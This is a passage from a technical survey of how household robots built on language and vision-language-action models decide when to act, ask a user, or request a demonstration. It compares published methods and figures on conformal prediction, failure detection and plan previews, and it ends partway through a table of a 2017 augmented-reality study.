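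Overconfidence also makes a robot ask too often. If the model is often confidently wrong on the calibration scenarios, it gives the right answers there tiny probabilities. The cut-off then has to fall until nearly every option passes. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports this over-asking with vision-language models in robots that choose between predicted movements.

A robot with a good model can still ask needless questions. If the user asks for a cola and would accept either Coke or Pepsi, the model may reasonably give each a probability of about 0.5. Both pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to bring, even though the answer doesn't matter. KnowNo has an extension for tasks with several acceptable answers, but it also asks whenever more than one option remains.

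*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 household instructions, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot succeeded on 84.5% of the instructions and asked for help on 77.5%. But it also asked for help on 51.3% of the clear instructions, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong about 35% of the time. Neither problem was visible in the overall success rate. Because the robot seldom acted without asking, it made only about eight confident errors per hundred instructions, but a user who took its silence as a sign that it had understood would have been misled about a third of the time.

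Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote a harder test, *AmbiK*, with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several on the counter. The robot should ask only about the second. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, including GPT-4, the strongest. With most combinations of method and model, the robot either almost always asked or almost never did, and the prediction sets were about the same size for both tasks in a pair. Telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases.

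This result weakens the case for KnowNo as a detector of ambiguity, but it doesn't contradict the coverage guarantee, which concerns only how often the right option stays in the set. A robot can meet that guarantee by asking about everything, or by asking at random often enough. Ivanova and colleagues also repeated the experiment on KnowNo's original instructions, with GPT-3.5, and got results close to the published ones. They attribute this to the original tasks, which were short and similar, with three or four objects in the scene. All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so the failure may be due more to the models than to conformal prediction. But a designer who wants to rely on set size should first test it on paired instructions of this kind.

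Ivanova and colleagues also argue that a robot shouldn't ask about every gap in an instruction. People expect it to ask when the answer depends on the user's taste, and otherwise to use common sense, such as washing the vegetables before making a salad. They are more tolerant of obvious questions when safety is at stake.

### Cutting the needless questions

To improve the probabilities, Liang and colleagues have the model reason about the ambiguity before it assigns them. They start with 400 tasks for which people have marked the valid options, and have the language model explain why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three most similar tasks and puts their explanations in the prompt. The model then writes its own explanation for the new case and answers the multiple-choice question. Conformal prediction is applied to the resulting probabilities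 as before. About 100 stored tasks were enough for satisfactory results.

On the same 200 instructions, this lowered the help rate from 77.5% to 63% and the share of clear instructions that led to a question from 51.3% to 6.4%. Success rose slightly, to 87.5%. The robot mostly dropped unnecessary questions, so the change is more useful than the 14.5-point fall in the help rate suggests. Confident errors were about as common as before. The robot acted alone on 37% of instructions and was wrong in 21.6% of those cases, or about eight in every hundred instructions.

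Liang and colleagues also tried the explanations without conformal prediction, having the model list the valid options directly. This version succeeded on 96.5% of instructions, never asked about a clear one, and was wrong only 3.8% of the time when it acted without asking. It beat the version with conformal prediction's guarantee on nearly every measure.

The comparison is a little unfair because the conformal version was set to a target success rate of 85%. With a higher target, it would have made fewer errors and asked for help more often. Without conformal prediction, the designer can't choose the success rate in advance and know, under the method's assumptions, that the robot will reach it. But for a user who cares only about how the robot behaves, that guarantee may not justify several times as many confident errors.

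*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model itself on examples of correct plans and recomputes the conformal cut-off at intervals during training. When both the right action and a wrong one pass the cut-off, the training penalises the strongest wrong action. This pushes the model towards prediction sets with a single option, but only after it has learned to include the right one.

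They tested this on a small language model with about a billion parameters, which moved through a grid and handled keys, balls and boxes. At 95% coverage, it asked for help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% for a model with ordinary training. The share of missions finished without asking for help rose from 41% to 50%. In scenes with unfamiliar objects, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6% of steps. The gain depended on the coverage target. At 85%, the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1%, but at 96% it fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

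Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Before training, the model was so often confidently wrong that every prediction set contained all six possible actions, and it needed help at every step. Missions in this grid, such as putting the yellow ball next to the red key, also leave little to interpret, so the questions that disappeared were probably about how to complete the mission rather than what the user wanted.

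### Following directions through a building

Navigation makes the multi-step problem worse, because routes differ in length and the available moves change at every step. A robot following directions such as "enter the second door" has to choose a neighbouring viewpoint or stop at each of perhaps a dozen steps, and one wrong turn changes what it sees afterwards.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) shows the problem with treating every step as a separate calibration example. With one navigation model, the prediction sets were meant to contain the right move 70% of the time, but they did so at only 61% of steps. Almost every set contained just one move, so the robot would hardly ever have asked for help.

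Their method, episode-normalised conformal prediction, gives each route one score from its worst step, much as KnowNo does for a plan. Before taking the worst step, it divides each step's score by two minus the model's highest probability at that step, so the robot keeps more options when no option is clearly the most probable. With this method, step coverage met every target in the tests, but the sets were larger. At a 90% target, the average set for the same navigation model grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7, while coverage rose from 85% to 97% of steps.

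Sets this large would make a robot ask constantly if it asked whenever more than one move remained. Feliren and colleagues therefore let it ask only when the set exceeds a chosen size. They simulated this with a helper that always knew the right move:

| When the robot asks | Help rate (steps) | Routes completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
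| More than 8 moves in the set | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move in the set | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first questions raise success the most. Increasing the help rate from zero to 6.4% of steps adds nearly 0.9 points of success per point of help, while increasing it from 32.3% to 68.7% adds only about 0.2. This gives the designer a more practical choice than KnowNo does, since they can pick the balance between questions and success that suits the user's patience. But the conformal guarantee no longer applies to routes with help, because each answer may send the robot somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. The experiment also had no human participants, and the researchers tried the set sizes on the same routes they report, so a designer would have to choose a size using other data.

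### Where the guarantee stops

The ranking argument holds only if the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones. When a family buys new pans for the kitchen, or a user gets used to the robot and gives shorter instructions, the old scores no longer describe the new situation. Feliren and colleagues found that route coverage matched its target almost exactly when calibration and test routes came from the same pool. When they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, coverage fell below the target in five of six conditions. Liang and colleagues gave KnowNo 100 instructions with unseen objects, and it succeeded on 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, against a target of 85%. In the grid world of Wang and colleagues, coverage held in new scenes. A shift therefore doesn't always cause results to miss the target, but the designer can't know beforehand whether it will.

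One solution, which Ren and colleagues suggest for future work, is to calibrate the robot in the user's own home. The user would tell the robot what they meant by each example instruction. At the researchers' pace, 400 single-step examples would take an hour and a half, and the user might have to redo some of them when the kitchen changes.

Coverage is also an average over all the instructions the robot receives. Suppose that out of 1,000 instructions, 900 are routine and 100 involve heat or blades. If the prediction set contains the right option in 810 of the routine cases and only 40 of the dangerous ones, coverage is exactly 85% and the robot meets its target, even though it fails on most of the dangerous instructions. The gaps that Liang and colleagues measured were much smaller. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded on 90.5% of clear instructions and 84.5% of ambiguous ones. With GPT-4, it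 succeeded on 83% of safety-critical instructions, but 64% of its prediction sets there contained an unsafe option, compared with 7% in the mixed test. A designer can calibrate separately for dangerous tasks, but this requires collecting enough examples of each kind. Separate calibration would also allow a stricter target for tasks where mistakes do more harm.

KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover perception errors. Its language model works from a text list of objects, so if the vision software has listed the steel bowl as a "grey plastic bowl", the model can be well calibrated for the list and still be wrong about the actual kitchen. Ren and colleagues call this reliance on the text, together with the assumption that the robot can carry out its steps, the main limitation of their work. The obvious fix is to include the vision model's confidence in the calibration, but that confidence can also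 be poorly calibrated. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model guess people's next actions from first-person kitchen videos. They ran it five times on each clip and combined the answers in several ways. The method that most often had the true action among its top ten guesses also had the worst-calibrated confidence in its first guess, while a single run had the best-calibrated.

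The guarantee also depends on users answering correctly, as the helper did in all of these experiments. If the robot asks about 67% of tasks and users choose wrongly in 5% of those, the success rate can fall by about three points. Users may make more mistakes than that when they can't see what the robot sees. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) studies this by keeping a robot's request for help the same and varying what the listener knows about the scene and the robot's interface. The unsafe options make wrong answers more dangerous. A user who has forgotten that one bowl is metal may pick it from the robot's list, and the robot will then cause the fire even though it asked.

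Finally, a robot can choose the right step and still fail to complete it. In the kitchen test, KnowNo picked a correct plan in 87% of tasks, above its 85% target, but the robot completed only 76%. In the other 11%, the robot failed to carry out a correct plan, for instance because the arm could not make the movement, so asking about the instruction would not have helped.

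## How a robot detects that it may fail at the movement

Suppose the user asks for the plastic bowl, only one bowl is plastic, and the VLA reaches for it. The gripper closes just short of the rim, and the robot moves on to the microwave with nothing in its hand. No clarifying question would have prevented this failure, because the robot had understood the request.

KnowNo's prediction sets don't transfer easily to movements. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) explains that a planner chooses among a few sentences, whereas a VLA produces a long series of small motor commands. The VLA's errors often build up gradually as the arm drifts or the gripper ends up slightly misaligned, so there may be no single moment when the robot picked the wrong option.

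### Why disagreement can mislead

Many VLAs start each movement from random noise, so the same image and instruction can produce different movements. A robot can generate several and check whether they agree, but this test can mislead in both directions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy) uses cup grasping to argue that uncertainty about the action is a poor guide to whether the task will fail. A cup can be picked up by the handle, the side or the rim, and ten samples spread over all three look very uncertain, yet every one may succeed. Conversely, ten nearly identical samples can all close the gripper short of the rim, and a robot that trusts their agreement makes a confident error.

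*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes another misleading case. While the arm moves with an empty gripper, it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed it at random, a network that imitates them perfectly will be very uncertain about the gripper. Its probabilities accurately reflect the demonstrations but don't indicate whether the task will succeed. The researchers conclude that confidence needs to be calibrated against the outcomes of whole tasks, not just against an expert's single actions.

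Unfamiliar surroundings are also an unreliable sign that a robot will fail. A new tablecloth may change every camera image without making the bowl any harder to grip. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) points out that situations unlike the training data don't always lead to failure, and that some failures happen in scenes that look normal.

### Comparing the signals

Most tests of failure detectors use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

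Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, compared several signals on 600 runs of each of two VLAs. This table shows one signal of each type:

| Signal | AUC on OpenVLA-OFT | AUC on π0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the action tokens | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Unsteadiness of the planned movement | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Distance of the internal state from normal runs | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The ranking of the first two signals reverses between the models, so a designer who chose a detector on one VLA and used it on the other could do no better than guessing. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT are also based on only 26 failures.

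**Action-token probabilities.** Some VLAs write movements as a string of tokens, much as a language model writes words, and assign each token a probability. Others, including π0, use flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a continuous movement and doesn't naturally produce token probabilities. Raw token probabilities are of little use for predicting failure. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested simple summaries of them, such as the average or the maximum, on tasks that their detectors had not seen in training, and the AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.63. It rose to between 0.57 and 0.83 when they trained a small network on the whole sequence of probabilities and the outcome of each run.

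Karli and colleagues also found that the sequence of uncertainty values contains more information than any single value. They trained a small network to decide at each step whether the robot should call for help, using four measures of uncertainty for every token. In one version, an expert marked each step where the robot's action did not contribute to the task. Another version required less labeling because the network learned only from whether each run had succeeded.

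| Help trigger | Help rate in successful runs (steps) | Help rate in failed runs (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold on uncertainty, set by conformal prediction | 3.1% | 11.8% |
| Network trained on run outcomes | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| Network trained on step labels | 4.7% | 47.2% |

The step labels made the trigger far more responsive to failing runs. The trigger also called for help about 0.7 times per successful run, so a user would still get needless calls. Labelling every step takes a lot of an expert's time, and experts can disagree about what counts as progress.

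A robot can treat disagreement between its predicted movements as a sign that it may fail. The predictions can come from one network or from several separately trained networks, called an ensemble. However, the robot can mistake a variety of valid movements for a sign of failure. Comparing predictions also takes time. Seligmann and colleagues found that detectors using 32 samples were too slow for real-time control, and a delay can itself disturb the movement.

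Their alternative takes less computation because it compares plans the robot has already made. A VLA often carries out only part of each planned movement before it plans again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. A large and persistent mismatch suggests that the robot keeps switching between different movements. This method avoids the cup problem to some extent, because a robot that keeps reaching for the handle produces consistent plans.

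Seligmann and colleagues combined this consistency check with a feature check, which measures how far the network's internal features are from those in its training data. They scored each check on a measure that combines false alarms and missed failures, where 1 is perfect. On a precise block task with one VLA, the consistency check scored 0.95 and the feature check 0.73. On a drawer task with another VLA, the scores were 0.83 and 0.90. A combined detector, which raises an alarm if either check does, scored 0.81 on the block task, clearly worse than the consistency check alone, and 0.91 on the drawer task. It was the only one of their detectors to do well on nearly all six real-world tasks.

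**Internal features.** *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a similar situation occurred in successful demonstrations. Each moment in the demonstrations gets a list of +1s and −1s chosen by simulated coin flips, and a small network learns to predict the list from the VLA's internal features. The network can learn the list exactly if a situation occurs only once, but if it occurs many times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. For a situation seen n times, the average squared prediction is about 1/n, so small predictions mean that the situation is familiar.

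The network also takes into account how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests failure after the robot should have lifted something. A final step uses a set of successful and failed runs to convert the familiarity score into a probability of success.

On π0.5, a newer flow-matching VLA that succeeded in about nine out of ten runs, VLAConf had an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a simple statistical model trained on the same kind of features. Good calibration alone isn't enough to decide when a robot should ask for help. A forecast that gave every run the same average chance of success had a calibration error of 0.017, lower than VLAConf's 0.062, but its AUC was exactly 0.5 because it couldn't separate the runs likely to fail from the rest.

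The results on a real arm are less convincing. Huang and colleagues recorded 151 runs and report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. VLAConf scored 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's actual success rate would have scored about 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Nobody would know those rates in advance, but a useful detector should still score better than that constant forecast, because it should distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

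Detectors that use internal features can also work well on one group of tasks and poorly on another. In a separate test on unseen tasks, Lyu and colleagues' feature monitor had an AUC of 0.97 on LIBERO's object tasks but 0.58 on the spatial tasks and 0.60 on tasks with varied goals. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well such a detector would work in a new kitchen.

### Updating the chance of success during the task

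A robot can update its estimated chance of success as it moves. When putting a bowl in the microwave, its estimate may start at 90%, drop to 60% when the gripper touches the rim at an angle, and fall to 10% when the bowl slips.

The simplest way to train such an estimate is to give every step the final outcome as its target. If the run fails, this labels every moment a failure, including the first few seconds, when nothing had gone wrong. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method for training agents by trial and error. Each estimate moves towards the estimate at the next step, and only the last one moves towards the actual outcome. In the example, if the robot fails, the 10% moves towards zero, the 60% towards 10%, and the 90% towards 60%. Over many runs, the estimates fall at the moments that tend to precede failures.

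The estimate with the lowest expected Brier score at each step is provably the *value function*, the expected final result given everything seen so far. Temporal-difference learning suits this problem because it is a common way to estimate that function.

The gains from temporal-difference training were uneven. For detectors that used only action probabilities, it reduced the Brier score on unseen tasks from 0.344 to 0.192 on one real robot, but only from 0.243 to 0.228 on another. Half of the second robot's runs failed, so always predicting a 50% chance of failure would have scored 0.25. For detectors that used internal features, the training sometimes improved the AUC a great deal and sometimes lowered it. A detector trained in LIBERO had an AUC of only 0.54 on a real robot arm, so a designer would probably have to collect new successful and failed runs for each type of robot.

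The robot can stop when its estimated risk gets too high. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set this limit with conformal prediction, using only successful runs. With a 10% error level, at least 90% of new successful runs should finish without an alarm, provided that they resemble the earlier ones. This guarantee limits needless stops but does not cover how many failures the robot will catch, though users would probably expect a safety guarantee to cover that.

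### What to do with a warning

A robot that predicts it will fail can sometimes choose a better movement without asking a person. Lyu and colleagues had π0 generate ten possible movements, predicted how far each would be from an expert's, and carried out the closest. Success on LIBERO's object tasks rose from 56% to 73%. Picking one of the ten at random gave 57%, so the improvement came from selecting by predicted distance. The method may reject a good grasp because nobody demonstrated it, which is a mild form of the cup problem.

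The robot can also pause before a failure. In trials near the edge of a real arm's reach, π0 triggered the arm's built-in protective stop in all 20 trials. With Lyu and colleagues' monitor, the robot paused before reaching the danger area in 16 of the 20 trials. The pauses did not complete the task, but they left the user with more options than a jammed arm would. *ReAP* (2026) also addresses earlier warning, by predicting the risk of a planned action rather than recognising visible failures.

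When a robot hands control to an expert, the timing matters. Huang and colleagues simulated a brief handover in the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, while random handovers in 9% of runs gave 89.7%. But they selected the runs after seeing each one from start to finish without help, which a robot in use could not do. More help was not always better, as handovers in 30% of runs gave a success rate of only 92%.

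A person's correction can also improve later attempts. A robot trained only on demonstrations soon gets into positions for which it has no example to follow. DAgger (dataset aggregation), published by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, addresses this problem. The robot acts, an expert supplies the right actions for the positions it reached, and the robot trains again on the enlarged dataset.

Later versions of DAgger differ mainly in who decides when the expert steps in. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches and takes over whenever they see fit. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot calls for help when several trained networks disagree. ConformalDAgger adjusts the threshold for calling the expert while the robot is in use. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a robot asking for a demonstration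 when it lacks confidence back to at least 2007.

HG-DAgger leaves the user in control, but they have to watch the robot constantly. EnsembleDAgger removes that need, but it interrupts the user whenever a cup has two good handles, even though either would work.

### Acting, asking or requesting a demonstration

*Uncertainty-aware policy steering*, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, judges movements by their likely results. It works like this:

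1. The robot's control network generates ten possible movements.
2. A *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras will see after an action, works out what each movement would lead to. The two networks take turns, so the prediction extends far enough to show a meaningful result.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in words, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".
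4. Another vision-language model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction decides which ones stay in the prediction set.

As with KnowNo, the robot acts if one movement remains and asks the user if several options remain. After the user answers, it repeats the check using that answer. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a demonstration, and a person steers the arm with a hand controller.

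Grasping a cup by the handle and grasping it by the rim have the same description, "the robot picks up the cup", so they count as one option. Two samples that put the cup in different bins remain separate options, and the robot asks which bin the user wants.

In the fourth step, the model tends to be biased towards whatever the samples show. Suppose the user says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side" and all ten samples use the right-hand hole. When asked directly which option is correct, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list what the user might mean, with probabilities, and then judge the options under each meaning. If it assigns 88% to the user being right-handed and 12% to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets about 12%, because no sample would suit a left-handed user. This is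 above a cut-off of 10%, so the robot asks. If the user is left-handed, the robot can then recognise that it needs a demonstration.

Having the model reason step by step before giving its probabilities worked badly. The model treated almost everything as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked a question nearly 100% of the time. Liang and colleagues had found that written reasoning greatly reduced needless questions, but their model could draw on explanations of similar tasks for which people had already marked the valid options. Without such explanations, reasoning may just produce more reasons for doubt.

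Yuan and colleagues compared how much of each run a person spent intervening. The figures are averages over 40 runs per task, before the robots learned from the corrections:

| Who or what calls for help | Cup in a bin (real robot) | Block in a hole (real robot) | Nut on a peg (simulation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty-aware policy steering | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| A person decides (HG-DAgger) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
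| Networks disagree (EnsembleDAgger) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Disagreement between networks led to far more intervention in every task, as the cup example suggests. The advantage over a human supervisor is harder to judge, because it is only 0.01 in the block task and a question counts as a single intervention step, however long the user takes to answer. In a 20-second run with 200 steps, a question that takes 10 seconds to answer would use as much of the user's time as 100 steps of steering. If half of the runs led to one such question, counting its full duration would add about 0.25 to the average, enough to put the method behind HG-DAgger in all three tasks. But the figures for HG-DAgger also leave out some of the user's time, since they don't count the time a person spends watching when nothing goes wrong.

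In the cup task, a version without calibration succeeded on 10 of 20 ambiguous instructions and made confident errors on 8. With calibration and questions, the robot succeeded on 13, made confident errors on 2 and correctly requested help on 5. After it had learned from people's corrections, it succeeded on 16 and never requested help, but its confident errors rose to 4. The numbers are small, but they show how a robot can become more capable and also fail without warning more often.

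The method also assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are accurate. If the world model shows the gripper closing around a bowl that it will miss, the robot proceeds without asking for help. Such errors are most likely in tasks that need precise contact. The cup task reached its 85% target, but the block and nut tasks fell slightly short, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of simulating contact.

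### Calibrating on whole-task failures

R2-VLA, the method that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and counting how many fail, so it doesn't have to predict what will happen. A dropped bowl counts as a failure just as a misunderstood instruction does. The target therefore applies to whether the task succeeds, which is what the user cares about, while KnowNo's target covered only the choice of plan.

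The VLA in this system receives a few recorded demonstrations of similar situations as examples. A small added network predicts how far the VLA's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted gap is below a threshold, the robot acts; otherwise, the expert supplies the action. Some of the network's training examples include misleading demonstrations, such as one from the wrong task, so that the network learns when such demonstrations cause the VLA to make mistakes.

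To choose the threshold, the designer tries several candidates. Each needs its own set of runs, because asking at one step changes everything that follows. Suppose the designer will accept a failure rate of at most 10% and does 100 runs with each candidate. One candidate produces 3 failures. If its true failure rate were exactly 10%, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer would be

p = P(B ≤ 3) = 0.008, where B follows a binomial distribution with 100 runs and a 10% chance of failure.

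For a candidate with 4 failures, p is 0.024. If the designer tested only one candidate and limited the chance of a wrong approval to 5%, either this candidate or the one with 3 failures would pass. Testing five candidates gives five chances of a wrong approval, so the designer divides the 5% by five and requires p to be at most 0.01. Only the candidate with 3 failures meets this stricter limit. The designer then chooses the passing candidate with the lowest help rate.

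This test is so strict that 4 failures in 100 runs aren't enough evidence that a robot meets a 10% failure limit, even though it probably does. More runs would help. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, increasing calibration runs from 50 to 400 reduced the help rate from 55.1% to 45.9% of steps, with success almost unchanged.

They tested three VLAs on four groups of LIBERO tasks, using ten candidate thresholds and 200 calibration runs:

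| VLA | Success without help | Success with help at random steps | Success with R2-VLA | Help rate (steps), both kinds of help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Choosing when to ask matters. Help at random steps raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points, while the same amount of help at well-chosen steps raised it by 9 to 11. But the robot needed a lot of help for the success it achieved. With π0-FAST, the expert supplied the action at almost half of all steps, and the robot still failed in 28% of runs. On the long tasks, the expert took over at 66% of steps and the success rate was 43%.

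R2-VLA met its success target in 11 of 12 settings and missed the other narrowly, with 78.9% against a target of 80%. However, the targets ranged from 35% to 80%, well below the reliability needed for a task such as carrying hot soup. A threshold passes the test for an 80% target only if at most 25 of 200 calibration runs fail, a success rate of at least 87.5%. Yet the three settings with that target later achieved only 78.9% to 83.2%. The calibration runs may have been easier than the later ones, in which case the guarantee would not strictly apply.

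These tests were all run in simulation, where a separately trained expert network was always available and answered immediately. On a real robot, testing ten candidates with 200 runs each would take about 33 hours at a minute per run, with an expert standing by throughout. R2-VLA also saves the expert's corrections as new examples, which reduced the need for help over time in the simulations. But each update changes how the robot behaves, so the designer has to recalibrate it every time.

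A user can answer "which bowl?" from the next room, but to correct a grasp they would have to come over and steer the arm with a controller, which many people could not do well. It may therefore often be better for a household robot to try another grasp or put the bowl down safely before calling the user.

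## What a preview shows and what users can do with it

A preview can prevent an error only if the user can see the error in it. Suppose the user asks the robot to heat a bowl of soup, and a glass of water stands between the arm and the microwave. The robot might take the wrong bowl, knock over the glass, or tilt the bowl and spill the soup. It can show its intention as a sentence, a list of steps, a simulated run, a virtual robot overlaid on the room, a picture of the goal or a predicted video. These reveal different errors:

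| Preview | Wrong bowl | Arm hits the glass | Soup spills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | Visible if the robot describes the bowl correctly | Hidden | Hidden |
| List of steps | Visible if the robot describes the bowl correctly | Hidden | Hidden |
| Simulated run | Visible | Visible if the simulation includes the glass | Hidden unless the simulation models liquids |
| Virtual robot in the room | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
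| Picture of the goal | Visible unless the door is closed | Hidden | Visible only if the model predicts it |
| Predicted video | Visible | Visible only if the model predicts it | Visible only if the model predicts it |

### Sentences and lists

A language-model planner works in words, so a sentence is the easiest preview to produce. But the model may write its reply to the user separately from the steps it sends to the robot, and the two may not match. *CarryOn* (2026), a robot assistance system, instructs its planner to make both describe the same act. If the robot has no skill that does what the planner intends, the planner must send no steps and tell the user what is missing. It must not substitute another action, because the user will believe the reply. Language models don't follow instructions perfectly, so it would be safer to have ordinary software write the sentence from the steps.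 Even then, if the vision software has mistaken steel for plastic, the sentence will repeat the mistake.

A list of steps also lets the user check the order and notice a missing step, such as opening the microwave door. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that plans tasks for two robot arms at a table. A language model, GPT-5.1, uses the user's instruction and the positions of the objects to build a plan from a fixed set of actions, such as "pick", "pour" and "pick and place". The user can open each action to see the smaller steps in it. Moving a bowl across the table takes nine smaller steps, seven of which are movements to a set of coordinates. A user who reads that the left arm will put the bowl at (0, 0, 1.03) still can't tell whether the elbow will hit a glass on the way.

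### Simulated runs

SHRIMP shows the movement itself by copying the objects' positions from a camera into a physics simulation that also contains both arms. The user can watch the whole plan or one step at a time and see, for example, whether a bowl dropped near the edge of a bin lands inside it or falls off.

The simulation contains only what the robot has perceived. If the camera misses a glass, the preview shows the arm moving through empty space where the glass actually stands. SHRIMP's object detection was sensitive to lighting, and the researchers had to keep adjusting the window blinds during their study.

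*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) tested whether a simulated run helps people judge a robot's plan. The software builds the simulation automatically from the robot's map of the scene. The 93 participants saw a photograph of the scene, along with either a video of the unprocessed 3D map or a video of the plan running in simulation, and predicted whether plans would succeed.

The simulation raised participants' accuracy by up to 18% for plans that contained an impossible step. In one such plan, a one-armed robot tried to open a fridge while holding a mug. People tend to miss this error because they would pick up the mug first and open the door with their other hand. But the simulation could display an error message for these plans, so participants may have relied on the message instead of judging the movement.

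The improvement was not statistically significant for questions about whether a plan the robot could fully carry out would produce the right result. The study had only two such questions, both about the same tower of blocks, so it is weak evidence either way. It does suggest that users shouldn't rely on a simulation to reveal a plan that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing.

PerceptTwin's simulations also can't show every change to an object. For example, an onion still looks whole after the virtual robot slices it. Building a detailed simulation of about 30 objects took around an hour, by which time someone may have moved the real ones. A quicker method, which uses ready-made models from a database, took five minutes but sometimes produced poor matches, such as a pickup truck for a van.

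### Letting users edit the plan

Schroder and colleagues tested SHRIMP with 35 people. Each person did one of three kitchen tasks: setting a table with a bowl, cup and spoon; pouring two cups into a bowl; or putting two cups and a bowl into a box. They repeated the task with three versions of the interface, in varying order. One version hid the plan, so users could change it only by rewording their instruction. Another showed the main steps but didn't let users edit them. The full version also showed the smaller steps and let users replay, reorder, add and edit them.

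Users rated their perceived control at 3.50 on a five-point scale with the full version, up from 3.15 with the version that hid the plan. Transparency, meaning how well users felt they understood the robot, rose from 4.34 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale. Both gains were statistically significant but modest, at roughly a third of the typical variation in the ratings. Task success and usability did not differ significantly between the versions.

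The view-only version did not significantly improve control or transparency over the version that hid the plan. Schroder and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to interact with the plan as well as see it. But the view-only and full versions didn't differ significantly on these measures either, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. The full version also showed more detail, so even a clear difference might not have been due to editing. All three versions included the simulated run, so the study can't show how much the simulation helped.

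Editing increased workload, with average scores on a standard questionnaire of 37.9 for the full version and 29.9 for the view-only one. When the three tasks were analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest. One participant found the extra controls unnecessary there because the robot already had the positions right. This fits the idea that editing is worth the effort only when the plan is likely to need changes. But only about a dozen people did each task, so the study could easily have missed extra workload in the harder ones.

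Participants revised their plans 6.9 times on average with the full version, compared with 3.7 times when the plan was hidden and 3.8 times when they could only view it. They also ran the simulation more often, 7.6 times compared with 4.7 and 4.3. Eight people did not use the editing controls as intended and put details such as positions into their written instructions. One asked the robot to move the bowl "to the left 3 inches" when they could have changed the number directly.

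Six participants reported that similar instructions produced different plans, so a user who rewords one detail of an instruction may also change parts of the plan they have already checked. They would then have to wait up to a minute and a half for the new plan and inspect all of it again. Editing a single position does not change the other steps.

### A virtual robot in the room

An augmented-reality headset can draw a virtual robot over the user's view of the real room. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for this. The user drags the virtual arm to a start and a goal position, and motion-planning software computes a path that avoids the objects in its digital model of the scene. The virtual robot then moves along the path. If the user is satisfied, they press a button to send the same trajectory to the physical robot.

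This preview shows the commands the robot will follow, and the user sees them against the real kitchen. The user can therefore notice the virtual arm passing through a glass, even if the planner has no record of the glass, but can't see whether the soup will slosh over the rim. The evaluation Ngui and colleagues list among their contributions covers frame rate and delays, not whether users catch errors.

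An earlier experiment did measure this. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people whether each of 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table:

| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Time per movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned movement in a headset, over the real table | 76% | 12.0 seconds |
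| Planned movement on a monitor, in a 3D view | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| The real arm moving, with a stop button | 60% | Not comparable |

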